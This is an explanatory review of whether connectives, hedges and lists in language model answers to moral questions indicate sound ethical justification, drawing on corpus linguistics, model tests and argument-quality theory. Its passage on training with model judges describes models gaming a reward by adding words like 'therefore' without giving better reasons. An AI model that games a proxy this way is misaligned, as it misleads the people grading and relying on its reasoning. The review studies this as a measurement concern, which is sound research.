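# Do connectives, hedges and lists in language model answers track the quality of ethical justification?

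## The markers, the question and what tracking means

Discourse connectives are words and phrases, such as "because", "therefore" and "although", that show how one part of a text relates to another. Language models often use them when answering moral questions, along with hedges, words of emphasis and numbered lists. These are all surface markers, meaning features of wording or layout that a program can count without judging the content. The ethical justification in an answer is the set of reasons it gives for its moral verdict. A justification is sound when its premises are acceptable, are relevant to the verdict and together support it against the main opposing considerations. It is still largely an open question whether surface markers are any guide to soundness. The question matters because developers now use automatic judges to grade and train models, and those judges may respond to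 wording.

Suppose someone has come across the profile of a friend's husband on a dating site and asks a model whether to tell her. An answer in the usual style (invented here for illustration) might run:

> You should probably tell her, because she is making plans that clearly depend on her marriage. However, the profile may be an old one. Here are some suggestions:
>
> 1. Check whether the profile is active.
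> 2. Speak to her alone.
> 3. Leave the decision to her.
>
> Therefore, your first step is to check the facts.

"Because" introduces a reason here, "however" an objection and "therefore" a conclusion. "Probably" and "may" make a claim less confident, and "clearly" makes it more confident. The practical advice is in a numbered list. An answer that gave a silly reason for telling her, or for keeping quiet, could use the same words in the same places.

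### The kinds of marker

Connectives differ by the relation they express. *WUGNECTIVES* (Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues, 2025), a test of what models infer from connectives, sorts "because" and "since" under reason; "so", "therefore" and "thus" under result; and "although", "even though" and "however" under concession. In a concession, one statement goes against what the other would lead one to expect. The paper gives the pair "I prefer Dubai to New York" and "I hate snowy winters". Anyone who knows the weather in the two cities will join them with "because", not "although", and can see the link even without a connective. Linguists call this link a discourse relation. Counting connectives therefore captures only the discourse relations that the writer spelled out.

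Hedges lower the writer's stated confidence and boosters raise it. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) treats hedging as language that signals "there may be more to the story", such as "I think", "it seems", "in some cases" and "it depends". The usual examples of boosters are "clearly", "obviously", "definitely" and "certainly". In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) combine the two into one score, the number of boosters minus the number of hedges per 100 words. A 50-word explanation with one "clearly" and no hedges scores +2. If it also contained two uses of "perhaps", it would score −2.

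Modal verbs express necessity ("must", "should") or possibility ("can", "may", "might"), and those expressing possibility overlap with the hedges. Lists, headings and bold type are layout features. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, include all of these, along with connectives and syntactic features, among the 101 features they follow through a model's training.

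Studies define hedging differently. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) look for four groups of words that qualify a claim: modals and similar words ("might", "perhaps"), first-person doubt ("I think", "unclear"), words of frequency and scope ("usually", "in many cases") and contrastive connectives ("however", "whereas"). Their study therefore treats "however" as a possible sign of hedging, while others treat it only as a connective. Hedging rates from different studies cannot be compared without first checking the word lists.

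Word lists also don't distinguish between a word's meanings. "Since" can introduce a reason or a date, and "may" can express doubt or permission, which is a problem in moral writing because it is so often about permission. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity of "may" and treat their modal count as an upper limit on real hedging. About 97% of the texts they scored contained modals, so only the rate per word could distinguish one text from another. Most texts contained no phrases of first-person doubt, so for those phrases the useful measure was the share of texts with at least one.

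### Training, reward and model judges

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Developers first train it on a large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers to make the words that actually came next more probable. People tend to write "because" before a reason, so the model learns to do the same. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, write that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning with human feedback turned such predictors into passable moral reasoners. Instruction tuning trains the model on examples of requests and good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a grader gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. Many recent systems also write out intermediate steps before the final answer, a change that the *International AI Safety Report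 2026* (2026) credits with much of the past year's gain in mathematics, coding and science. Researchers can count markers in those steps as well as in the answer.

Rewards apply to the whole answer, including its wording, so if graders prefer answers that contain "therefore", training will make the word more frequent, whatever the reason for the preference. There is some reason to suspect that moral language has spread this way. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined 13 models and found that they overwhelmingly used the language of the highest stages of moral development, regardless of their size or how the researchers prompted them. The paper calls this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught the models how mature moral reasoning sounds without the development that normally underlies it. It infers this from correlations, however, and a model that had learned to reason well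 would presumably use mature language too.

The grader can also be a language model, called a model judge, that receives a text, some criteria and a request for a score, or two texts and a request to pick the better one. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes model judges as a scalable and cost-effective alternative to human evaluation, but notes doubts about their reliability. Zhu and Lazar say it is standard practice to have model judges score open-ended answers against a list of criteria.

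Counting connectives such as "because" costs almost nothing, but assessing moral reasoning without such markers can be expensive. *MoReBench* (2025) tests moral reasoning with 1,000 dilemmas. For this test, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for what a good answer should contain or avoid, and a second expert reviewed each set. Language models then scored the answers. GPT-5, the model judge that agreed best with human experts, cost $156.12 to run in the trial, while GPT-oss-120b did nearly as well for $1.91.

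Training multiplies the number of judgments needed. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had a small model write eight arguments for each prompt and then compare every pair in both orders, making 56 comparisons per prompt. With 780 prompts, one pass through the data takes more than 43,000 comparisons. The full run made two passes in about a day, faster than any panel of philosophers could make that many comparisons.

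Ethics also lacks an answer key. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but it has no comparable way to check a moral verdict, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva call correctness in normative judgment undefined. Evaluators can instead test whether a model agrees with people. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations mainly do this, which leaves the reasoning behind a verdict unexamined. Expert criteria like those of *MoReBench* come closer to assessing the reasoning, but they are incomplete. When Zhu and Lazar had models write criteria for the same dilemmas, they found 5,748 cases where only the model listed a consideration and 2,542 where only the human did, in a sample of dilemmas chosen to favour the humans. Some of the models' extra points may be padding, but a low score against an expert's list can still result from omissions in the list. These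 difficulties make signs that a program can count appealing.

### What it means for a marker to track quality

To say that a marker tracks quality is to make three claims, and people often slide from the weakest to the strongest.

The weakest sense of tracking is correlation: texts with more of the marker tend to have better justifications. Automated essay scoring, in which software learns to reproduce human marks, has long relied on such correlations. A correlation found in one set of texts may not hold in another. Vajjala (2016), in *Automated assessment of non-native learner essays*, tested a wide set of linguistic features on two collections of exam essays. The features predicted the marks well in both, but the most predictive ones differed.

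A stronger claim is that the marker adds information once one knows the text's length, its topic and its writer. Length is the obvious worry, since a long answer has room for more reasons and for more uses of "because", and the two counts will rise together even if the word itself tells the grader nothing. *MoReBench* faced the same problem with its own scores, because longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion. Its stricter version multiplies a model's average score by 1,000 and divides by the average length of its answers in characters, so that a score of 60 earned at 2,000 characters becomes 30. That is a blunt correction, as it penalises a second thousand characters of good argument exactly as it penalises waffle. The more common method is a regression such as

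$$Q = a + bM + cL + (\text{topic}) + (\text{writer}),$$

where $Q$ is the quality of the justification, $M$ the rate of the marker and $L$ the length. The marker adds information if $b$ stays clearly different from zero with the other terms present.

Any test of tracking should account for topic and writer. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva retold the same everyday conflicts in the third person, models worded their explanations more confidently, by 0.082 on the scale of boosters minus hedges per 100 words. The shift is small, but it came from how the story was told, not from the moral facts. Henselmans and colleagues compared nine models and found that two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, accounted for 67.8% of all failed defences. Claude also used phrases of first-person doubt in 34.8% of its defences, against 17.4% for the other models. If all nine models are pooled, such phrases will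 be associated with failure partly because Claude uses them more often and also produced many of the failures. That association doesn't show whether Claude's more doubtful answers are worse than its less doubtful ones, which is what a grader of Claude's answers would want to know.

The strongest claim is that the relation between marker and quality survives when writers are rewarded for using the marker. Step counters show how a correlation can fail this test. Among people who wear one out of curiosity, those who log more steps are on the whole fitter. If a health insurer then cuts the premium of anyone who logs 10,000 steps a day, some customers will walk more, but others will clip the counter to a dog or shake it by hand. After a while a high count no longer picks out the fitter customers, although the device works as before. The insurer wanted fitness but rewarded a proxy, something easy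 to measure that stands in for it. Customers who raise their count without getting fitter are gaming the proxy.

A model can game a reward in this sense without intending to. Training makes high-scoring answers more probable, so if "therefore" raises the score, more answers will contain it. The harm depends on the easiest way to raise the score. Inserting a connective takes one word, while finding a better premise may take much more. But rewarding connectives could also improve the reasons given, since a writer who has to finish a sentence that begins with "because" must at least produce a candidate reason, and some of those reasons will be good. Correlations among writers who were not rewarded cannot establish which effect is larger. That requires applying the reward and then examining the reasons.

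### Where the evidence comes from

Several fields provide partial evidence on this question. Research on student writing has essays marked by humans, and argument mining, the automatic detection of claims, premises and their relations, has produced collections of arguments rated for quality. Most of these essays and arguments are not about ethics. Other researchers have studied the wording of models' moral answers, the reactions of human raters and model judges, and the effects of reinforcement learning, but most of the work on models' ethics does not count words.

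Very few studies measure connectives and ethical soundness in the same texts. Henselmans and colleagues come closest. They had the nine models defend their verdicts on 200 moral dilemmas against critical questions, scored the defences for argument quality, and compared the scores with the rates of hedges and contrastive connectives. But they did not count "because" or "therefore", and two model judges gave the scores, with a person deciding only where the two disagreed about a failure. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues did count "because", and tracked it through training on a reward for argument quality, but no human graded their model's arguments. *MoReBench* includes the experts' criteria for good reasons but no counts of connectives. None of the three provides both a count of how often a model wrote "because" and a philosopher's rating of the reasons that followed.

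## What connectives assert and what they leave open

There is a natural argument for treating connectives as a sign of good justification:

1. A justification gives reasons for a verdict.
2. Connectives mark reasons.
3. Writers who mark more of the relations between their statements have worked out more of them.

If all this is right, a text with more connectives will tend to contain a better justification. Essays and collections of arguments provide some data on whether writers who mark more relations have worked out more of them. The claim that connectives mark reasons can mean two things.

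Someone who writes "the lie was wrong because she relied on him" asserts that the lie was wrong, that she relied on him, and that her reliance counts against the lie. Someone who writes "the lie was wrong because it was a Tuesday" makes three assertions of the same form, and the last is false. Both sentences fit the claim that connectives mark reasons if a reason is whatever the writer presents as one. But the argument works only if connectives mark actual reasons, and the sentence about Tuesday is a counterexample. A connective is still useful because it commits the writer to a further claim that readers can check, though that claim may be false.

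The weaker reading has some experimental support. In *Using Masked Language Model Probabilities of Connectives for Stance Detection*, Stodden, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023) had a language model estimate the probability of "because", "but", "so", "although" and similar words appearing between a claim and a premise. A simple classifier using only those probabilities could distinguish premises that supported the claim from those that attacked it, with an accuracy the researchers call surprisingly high. So connectives do go with support and attack, but the classifier relied on how well each word would fit the gap, which depends on the two statements and is the same whether or not the writer used the word.

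### Relations with and without a connective

The Penn Discourse Treebank, a collection of about a million words from the *Wall Street Journal* with discourse relations labelled by hand, shows how often writers leave connectives out. *Reflections on the Penn Discourse TreeBank, Comparable Corpora, and Complementary Annotation* (Prasad, Webber and Joshi, 2014) describes how annotators labelled these relations. Where a connective joined two stretches of text, they recorded an explicit relation and its meaning. Where two neighbouring sentences in a paragraph had no connective, they looked for one they could insert without changing the sense. For example, one article reports a gradual ban on asbestos and then adds that almost all remaining uses will be illegal by 1997. "As a result" fits between the two sentences, so the annotators recorded an implicit relation of result.

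They found 18,459 explicit relations and 16,224 implicit ones. In another 624 cases, a connective would have been redundant because the writer had already signalled the relation with another phrase, such as "One reason is". The proportions vary a good deal by type of relation.

| Type of relation | Explicit | Implicit | Share explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contingency (causes and conditions) | 3,741 | 4,255 | 47% |
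| Comparison (contrast and concession) | 5,589 | 2,503 | 69% |
| Expansion (additions, details, examples) | 6,423 | 8,861 | 42% |
| Temporal | 3,696 | 950 | 80% |

A program that counted connectives in these articles would find most of the contrasts but fewer than half of the causes and conditions. Conditions usually come with an "if", so the share for causes alone is probably lower. The program would therefore detect a text's objections more reliably than its reasons. The counts also leave out many relations inside sentences. The third version of the corpus added about 10,000 of these. About 5,000 had an explicit connective and 4,200 were implicit, according to the Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC), which distributes the corpus.

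Writers can also leave the connective out of arguments about what people ought to do. Dorgeloh, Kawaletz and colleagues (2024), in *Using Discourse Connectives to Test Genre Bias in Masked Language Models*, compare "Masking should be mandated because it keeps everyone safe" with a version that gives the same reason but has a full stop in place of "because". They collected 81 arguments from *New York Times* editorials on the pandemic, each with one claim and one premise, and report that 74% had no connective between the two (their table swaps the labels, but the text is clear). They picked the arguments to try out their method, so the figure is not an estimate for editorials in general.

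Their explanation is that writers spell out a relation when readers would not otherwise expect it. People who open an editorial expect arguments, and when they read "should", they expect a reason to follow. To test this, the researchers took BERT, an early language model trained on books and Wikipedia, and trained it further on 2,458 editorials. After this training, BERT gave connectives an even lower probability between claim and premise. RoBERTa, a related model whose original training already included news, showed no significant change. If this explanation is right, a moral argument may have few connectives just because its reasoning is easy to follow.

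### Three uses of "because"

When writers do use "because", it can introduce quite different things. The linguist Eve Sweetser distinguished three uses in 1990, and the story of the friend's husband on the dating site can illustrate them:

- "He made a profile because he was lonely" gives a cause in the world.
- "He must be looking for someone, because the profile is new" gives a ground for a belief. The new profile didn't make him look for anyone.
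- "Have you told her yet? Because she's on her way over" gives a reason for a speech act, here the asking of the question.

Prasad, Webber and Lee (2018), in *Discourse Annotation in the PDTB*, describe similar distinctions in the third version of the Penn corpus, where annotators can mark that a relation involves an unstated belief or speech act. They apply the belief label to a sentence about a deadline that "has been extended once and could be extended again". The earlier extension is a reason to think another is possible.

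In ethics, explaining an act also differs from justifying it. "He lied because he was afraid" explains the lie, but a reader can accept it and still not know whether he should have lied. "The lie was wrong because she relied on him" gives a reason for a moral verdict. The difference depends on what the writer uses the fact after "because" to support, since fear can also support a moral judgment, as in "he was less to blame because he was afraid". A model could write a page on why the husband made the profile, why the friend might be upset and why people avoid awkward conversations, with a correct "because" in every sentence, and still give no reason for telling her or keeping quiet.

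Sweetser's categories also do not settle which sentences justify a verdict. In "the lie was wrong because she relied on him", her reliance is a candidate for what made the lie wrong, and it gives some guidance about other cases, such as a lie to someone who doesn't rely on the speaker. In "the lie must have been wrong, because everyone who heard about it was appalled", the reaction is some evidence that the lie was wrong, but it leaves open what was wrong with it. Both reasons support the verdict, but counting "because" does not distinguish them.

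Models have trouble with some of these distinctions too. In *DiscoTrack*, Bu, Levine and Zeldes (2025) gave GPT-5 pairs of text spans in 12 languages and asked it to choose from 17 discourse relations. Without worked examples, it was right 48% of the time. Its most common error, made 222 times, was labelling a causal relation as an explanation. The paper illustrates the difference with "Kim fell because Mary pushed her", which gives a cause in the world, and "this hat will fit because I've had the same one before", which gives a ground for a claim. Some of these errors may be due to the instructions, which defined an explanation as a reason, justification or supporting information, since a cause could easily pass for a reason. Still, anyone who plans to use a model to separate justifications from causal explanations should check its labels by hand first.

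### One word, several relations

Some connectives don't reliably signal a reason. According to the 2014 paper by Prasad and colleagues, about half the uses of plain "since" in the Penn corpus concern time, and some concern both time and cause. When two annotators could choose "both" for the 184 uses of "since", one chose it 21 times and the other 16. "So" can introduce a result, but it can also intensify an adjective ("so short"), stand in for a verb ("do so") or open a new topic ("So, OK kids"). "And" can imply a cause as well as simple addition, and annotators marked both meanings in 138 places.

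A connective can also leave readers to infer part of the relation. In one experiment the paper describes, 52 people filled a gap before the word "instead". In "Logically, she should be dead. Instead, she feels fine", 50 put in "but". In "He suspected he shouldn't say that. Instead he lied", 49 put in "so". Readers took the lie to follow from his suspicion and the woman's good health to be unexpected, although both passages use "instead".

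*The Odyssey of Commonsense Causality* (2024) lists 30 expressions that the Penn corpus labels as marking a result. They include "therefore", "thus" and "hence", but also "and", "but", "in other words" and "that is". Counting only the obvious words misses results that writers introduced in other ways, but counting all 30 also counts many sentences that express no result.

"In other words" and "that is" usually introduce a restatement, for which the Penn scheme has a separate label, equivalence. A writer can also put "because" in front of a restatement, as in "Reading her diary is wrong because it is morally unacceptable." This sentence is grammatical but gives someone who doubts the verdict no reason to accept it. Longer versions are harder to spot. "Reading her diary is wrong because it violates her privacy, and it violates her privacy because nobody should read a diary without permission"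 is circular unless there is an independent reason for that rule. Counting connectives can't distinguish circular uses of "because" from uses that introduce a reason.

### Whether models use the connective that fits

All of this assumes that the writer knows which relation a connective expresses, but early language models often used connectives that didn't fit. In *Assessing Discourse Relations in Language Generation from GPT-2*, Ko and Li (2020) studied a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters, the model's adjustable numbers. They trained one copy further on casual conversations and had it write replies. They gave the original model the start of a human-written sentence, up to and including the connective, and had it write the rest. They then blanked out the connectives in about 1,200 sentences from each condition. Five people read each sentence and chose the group of connectives that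 fitted best, or none.

When at least three of the five readers agreed, GPT-2's connective matched their choice in 81.5% of the sentences from the further-trained model and 74.9% of those from the original. The match was above 90% when all five agreed, and far lower when only three did (64.3% and 53.2%). The most common error was using a connective for a relation that did not hold. The further-trained model also used connectives in 26% of its replies, compared with about 11% in the human conversations it had learned from.

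Ko and Li then trained a second model to replace the connectives. For the original GPT-2, this raised the match from 74.9% to 80.4%, excluding sentences for which the second model found no suitable connective. The second model changed only the connectives, so it improved the wording without changing the reasons.

In *Pragmatic competence of pre-trained language models through the lens of discourse connectives*, Pandia, Cong and Ettinger (2021) tested eight BERT-type models, which fill gaps in a text. On 17,476 examples from the Penn corpus, the models ranked the original connective above 65 alternatives 42% to 66% of the time. Much of this accuracy came from their tendency to choose "and". On connectives of result, such as "so" and "therefore", accuracy ranged from 9% to 34%.

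The same study includes a stricter test made of 30 pairs of short stories. In one pair, Mr. Brown needs both glasses and shoes, and the glasses are more urgent. The missing connective should be "therefore" or "so" if he then goes to the optician, and something like "however" if he goes to the shoe shop. Almost all the other words are the same, so picking the right connective requires working out whether his choice follows from what came before. Seven of the eight models got both versions right in at most 10% of pairs. The best did so in 30%, and guessing would give about 25%. One model was right on 90% of the "however" stories and 10% of the "therefore" stories, as one would expect if it was simply biased towards "however". A score for a single connective can therefore be very misleading.

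Larger models still tended to report causes that a sentence did not assert. *Constructions Are So Difficult That Even Large Language Models Get Them Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2024) tested models on sentences with "so ... that". In "I was so happy that I cried", the happiness causes the crying. In "I was so sure that he had left", the words after "that" only specify what the speaker was sure of. Every model scored below 20% when asked whether sentences of the second type contained a causal relationship. Llama 2 answered yes for more than 90% of the sentences of every type.

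In these tests, a model may choose the right word from what it knows about opticians or crying. Brubaker and colleagues removed that help in *WUGNECTIVES* by using invented words. From "Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes", a reader can conclude that wugs are leafy vegetables. "Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes" supports the same conclusion, but only a reader who understands "although" will draw it. They wrote 740 such statements and put each into 12 differently worded questions, for a total of 8,880 items. They tested 17 openly available models with up to 14 billion parameters.

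On causal connectives, 13 of the 17 models scored at least 55%, where chance is 50%. Only one scored above 75% on both words like "because" and words like "therefore", and it was the only model trained to reason in writing before answering. Every model scored at chance on words like "although" and "however", and many scored below chance when "although" opened the sentence. Models did no better on more common connectives, and larger models were not clearly better than smaller ones. People also find concessions harder to process than causes, but they still do better than chance.

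Such a weakness would matter in ethics, because a sound justification has to address opposing considerations, which writers often introduce with "although" or "however". It may not show up much in practice. When the researchers replaced the invented words with real ones, as in a preference for mangos over kale, scores rose and larger models did better, although concessions remained the hardest. Most moral questions people ask a model are about familiar things such as promises, money and families, where it can rely heavily on general knowledge. The models tested were also small by current standards, so the result doesn't set a limit on what a leading model could do.

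Newer work shows that a small model can use a connective to choose the right word in simple sentences. Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, had two models complete sentences with "able" or "unable". The right word after "She breaks rules, so she was" is "unable", but it becomes "able" if "yet" replaces "so". Other sentences reverse this, so a model can't succeed by always pairing "so" with the same word. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters had an F1 score of 0.96, and Mistral with 7 billion had 0.80, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrong answers. The final test had only 30 examples, which ChatGPT helped write.

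The researchers also ran Llama on a sentence with "so" and on its twin with "yet", then copied the internal state at the connective from one run into the other to see whether the answer changed. Llama processes text in successive layers, and copying the state in the early and middle layers changed the answer. In later layers the swap had no lasting effect, which suggests that the model had already passed the information on. The connective therefore helped determine the answer, but some layers pushed towards "unable" whatever the right answer was.

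Recovering a relation that the writer left unstated is harder. In *DiscoTrack*, Bu and colleagues gave GPT-5 pairs of English sentences and asked which connective, if any, a person would put between them. It scored about 24%, even with worked examples. The two human annotators did better, but this was also their worst task, and Bu and colleagues call it partly subjective. GPT-5 scored only about 47% at marking the connectives already present in English sentences, even when given a list of possible ones. A plain word search may be a safer way to count connectives.

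Labelling relations is difficult partly because each corpus has its own rules. *Japanese Discourse Structure Analysis Based on Segmented Discourse Representation Theory Using LLMs* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.5 labelled relations in English dialogue, its F1 score for remarks that comment on an earlier one was 0.33 without examples and 0.52 with four. Llamipa, a system trained for the task, reached 0.58. The examples probably helped by showing what the annotators meant by a comment, since four are too few to teach GPT-5.5 much English. But examples lowered GPT-5's accuracy at choosing relations in *DiscoTrack* from 48% to 38%.

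None of these experiments used moral arguments, and a model could pass all of them and still argue badly. Ko and Li counted a connective as correct if readers would have chosen one with the same meaning. Given "You shouldn't tell her, ___ nobody likes bad news", most readers would presumably write "because". The word fits, since the second clause gives a reason for keeping quiet, but it is a poor reason for letting a friend go on planning her life around a marriage that may be ending.

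## What makes an ethical justification sound

Suppose a manager has promised an employee to keep her illness private. While she is away for treatment, the colleague covering her work, who joined the team last year, asks the manager why she is gone. The illness doesn't endanger anyone else, and the employee doesn't mind people knowing when she will be back. The manager asks a language model what to tell the colleague. Its answer will probably give reasons, and the strictest standard for judging them comes from formal logic.

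### Valid arguments with true premises

In logic, an argument is valid if its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example of a valid but unsound argument: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, and therefore all toasters are time-travel devices. The "therefore" is used correctly, but the premises are false. A bad argument can still have a true conclusion, so a flaw in a model's reasons does not show that its verdict is wrong.

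Few moral arguments are valid as people write them. "You promised to keep her illness private, therefore you shouldn't tell him" is invalid, because the premise would still be true if she had a dangerous infection, and then you probably should tell him. Adding the premise that people should always keep their promises would make the argument valid, but hardly anyone believes that premise. A more careful repair adds two premises: people should keep a promise unless there is a stronger reason to break it, and there is no stronger reason here. This makes the argument valid with plausible premises, but the difficulty is now deciding whether the last premise is true, and checking the argument's form doesn't help with that.

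Arguments like the manager's are defeasible, which means that new information can undo the support for the conclusion without making any premise false. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) describes most arguments in ordinary language this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* distinguishes two ways a moral reason can lose its force. Something else may outweigh it, as a danger to the rest of the team would outweigh the manager's promise. Or some fact may disable it, so that it is no longer a reason at all. If the employee had extracted the promise by threats, for example, the manager might have no reason to keep it.

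### Acceptable, relevant and sufficient premises

Informal logic studies the arguments people use in public debate, at work and in private life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic*, the field grew in the 1970s, partly because teachers were dissatisfied with formal logic as a way of training people to assess such arguments. Its standard for a good argument is cogency. Wachsmuth and colleagues, drawing on the informal logicians Johnson and Blair, call an argument cogent if it passes three tests:

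- Its premises are acceptable, meaning that it is rational to believe them. This replaces the logician's demand for truth, which people often cannot establish.
- Its premises are relevant, meaning that they count for or against the conclusion.
- Its premises are sufficient, meaning that together they make it rational to draw the conclusion.

In the manager's case, "He only joined last year" is an acceptable premise because it is true, but it is irrelevant to whether to reveal the illness. "She would rather he didn't know" is acceptable and relevant, but it may not be sufficient, because people have many preferences that others needn't follow. Adding that she relied on a promise when she told the manager makes the argument much stronger.

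The promise is relevant because of a general rule that people should keep their word. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, in *The Uses of Argument* (1958), called such a rule a warrant. It justifies the step from a fact to a conclusion, and writers usually leave it out. Toulmin's model also includes rebuttals, the circumstances in which the warrant does not apply, such as coercion. Stating the warrant helps test a reason. The warrant behind "he only joined last year" would have to be something like "new staff may not know why colleagues are absent", which few people would accept once they saw it written down.

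An argument can pass these tests with very few words to mark its structure. Wachsmuth and colleagues give an example from a BBC ethics page. The first premise is that all people, including murderers, have a right to life that they cannot lose, and the second is that an execution violates this right. The original text has no "because" or "therefore", and the conclusion that the death penalty is wrong is left unstated. They still judge the argument clear and apparently sound by the standards of informal logic, though they add that some readers would reject the first premise.

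### The Wachsmuth taxonomy and how far experts agreed

Cogency is one part of a larger scheme that Wachsmuth and colleagues built from theories of argument going back to Aristotle. The scheme has 15 dimensions: an overall score, three main dimensions and their 11 subdimensions.

| Side | Main dimension | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | Cogency: the premises justify the conclusion | Acceptability, relevance and sufficiency of the premises |
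| Rhetorical | Effectiveness: the text persuades its audience | Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriateness, arrangement |
| Dialectical | Reasonableness: the text helps to settle the issue | Acceptability to the audience, relevance to settling the issue, rebuttal of foreseeable objections |

*Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) calls this the most commonly adopted taxonomy in the field. Researchers still use it with language models. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) has models compare arguments on the same three sides, and De Kuthy, Meurers and colleagues include all 15 dimensions in the instructions for their model judge. Connectives are not one of the 15 dimensions, but they would mainly affect clarity and arrangement, which are on the rhetorical side.

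To try the scheme out, Wachsmuth and colleagues took 320 posts from online debate portals, on issues such as whether to ban plastic water bottles. Three of them scored each post from 1 to 3 on every dimension, and all three agreed that 304 of the posts contained an argument. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. In a pilot with seven annotators and simpler guidelines, alpha was at most 0.22 on any dimension. After they had revised the guidelines, it ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality, with 0.44 for cogency.

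Even these modest figures overstate agreement, since each comes from whichever two of the three annotators agreed best. Wachsmuth and colleagues also report that at least two of the three gave the same score in 87.5% to 98% of cases, though three people choosing among three scores at random would do so 78% of the time. All three gave the same score for cogency in 40.1% of cases, well above the 11% expected from random scoring, but they were still not unanimous on most posts.

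When experts agree this weakly, a model judge can agree with them as well as they agree with each other without being very accurate. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested a judge with 31 billion parameters on the same posts. Its rank correlation with each expert was between 0.45 and 0.47, while the experts' correlations with one another ranged from 0.43 to 0.55.

Ethics depends heavily on rebutting objections, and the posts provide little evidence about that. On this dimension, 231 of the 304 posts got the lowest score and only one got the highest. That post opposed the ban on plastic bottles and answered the complaint about pollution by pointing to compostable bottles. Agreement as measured by alpha was also low, at 0.27, even though the three annotators gave identical scores more often here than on any other dimension. Alpha discounts agreement expected by chance, which is high when most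 posts get the same score.

### What ethics adds

The tests so far apply to non-ethical arguments as well as ethical ones. Zhu and Lazar break moral reasoning into four abilities: identifying the morally relevant facts, turning them into moral considerations, weighing conflicting considerations, and recommending an action that fits the result. A sound ethical justification needs to show what each of the four produces.

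Many tests make picking out the relevant facts look easier than it is. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) criticise existing evaluations for relying on scenarios that identify the relevant features in advance. A real request from the manager might also mention the colleague's job title, the office layout and last week's argument about the rota. A sound answer would pick out the fact that he is covering her work and ignore the argument about the rota.

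The answer must then connect the facts to some principle that covers the case. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that first turns an abstract value into a precept for the situation, then checks the likely consequences of each action against it. For the manager, the value of loyalty might become "don't reveal what she told you in confidence". Telling the colleague about the illness would violate that precept, but giving him the date of her return would not.

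They start from values because they doubt that any precept, such as "do not lie", holds in every situation. Philosophers who share this doubt are called particularists. Zhu and Lazar likewise allow that people may weigh considerations "with principles or without principles". Demanding a universal rule would therefore be too strict. But anyone who says that a promise matters in one case and not in a similar one should be able to explain the difference, and the explanation usually relies on a principle of some kind.

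A sound answer must also address the strongest objection. Wachsmuth and colleagues note that requiring a reply to every possible objection would be hopeless, because there may be infinitely many. They adopt a weaker requirement from the logician T. Edward Damer, that writers should answer the objections they can anticipate. The obvious objection here is that the colleague needs some information to do his job. Replying only to a weaker one, such as that he may be curious, would not be enough.

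Finally, the verdict has to fit the reasons, and that involves comparing it with every serious alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on weighing reasons discusses a standard principle for this. If $W(a,b)$ is the weight of the reasons for doing $a$ when the alternative is $b$, then

$$a \text{ is permissible} \iff W(a,b) \ge W(b,a) \text{ for every alternative } b.$$

The entry uses a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm to show why "every" matters. On the way to meet a friend at a café, as promised, you see a child in a burning building. You can save the child and suffer severe burns, keep your promise, or stand and watch. Suppose that saving the child has a weight of 100, keeping the promise 25 and avoiding the burns 500. Compared with saving the child, watching is favored by 500 to 100. But you would also avoid the burns by going to the café, so avoiding them gives you no reason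 to watch rather than keep your promise. In that comparison, the promise outweighs watching by 25 to 0. Watching is therefore impermissible, although someone who compared it only with saving the child would have approved it.

The numbers are only illustrative, and as the entry acknowledges, the principle forbids the rescue when they are used, which is surely wrong. Philosophers have proposed refinements to deal with that, but a justification still needs to consider all the options. In the manager's case, an answer that considers only telling the truth about the illness and lying about it will miss the option of declining to give the reason.

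### Qualities that resemble soundness

Zhu and Lazar reject the idea that moral reasoning means listing as many considerations as possible, though a long list can look like sound reasoning. Other qualities are easier to mistake for soundness because they often accompany it.

One is persuasiveness, which the Wachsmuth taxonomy calls effectiveness and scores separately from cogency. Within each annotator's ratings, cogency had an average correlation of 0.81 with effectiveness, compared with 0.55 with arrangement and 0.41 with clarity. This may be because good reasons persuade experts. But the same person gave both scores, so a favourable impression of a post could have raised both. The correlation also might not hold if writers were rewarded for persuasiveness.

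Academic vocabulary can also make a justification seem better than it is. "Respect for autonomy and the integrity of professional relationships militate against disclosure" sounds more sophisticated than "you promised her", but it is a worse reason in this case because it leaves out the promise. Someone who scored answers by the maturity of their moral language, for example by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, could easily prefer the first.

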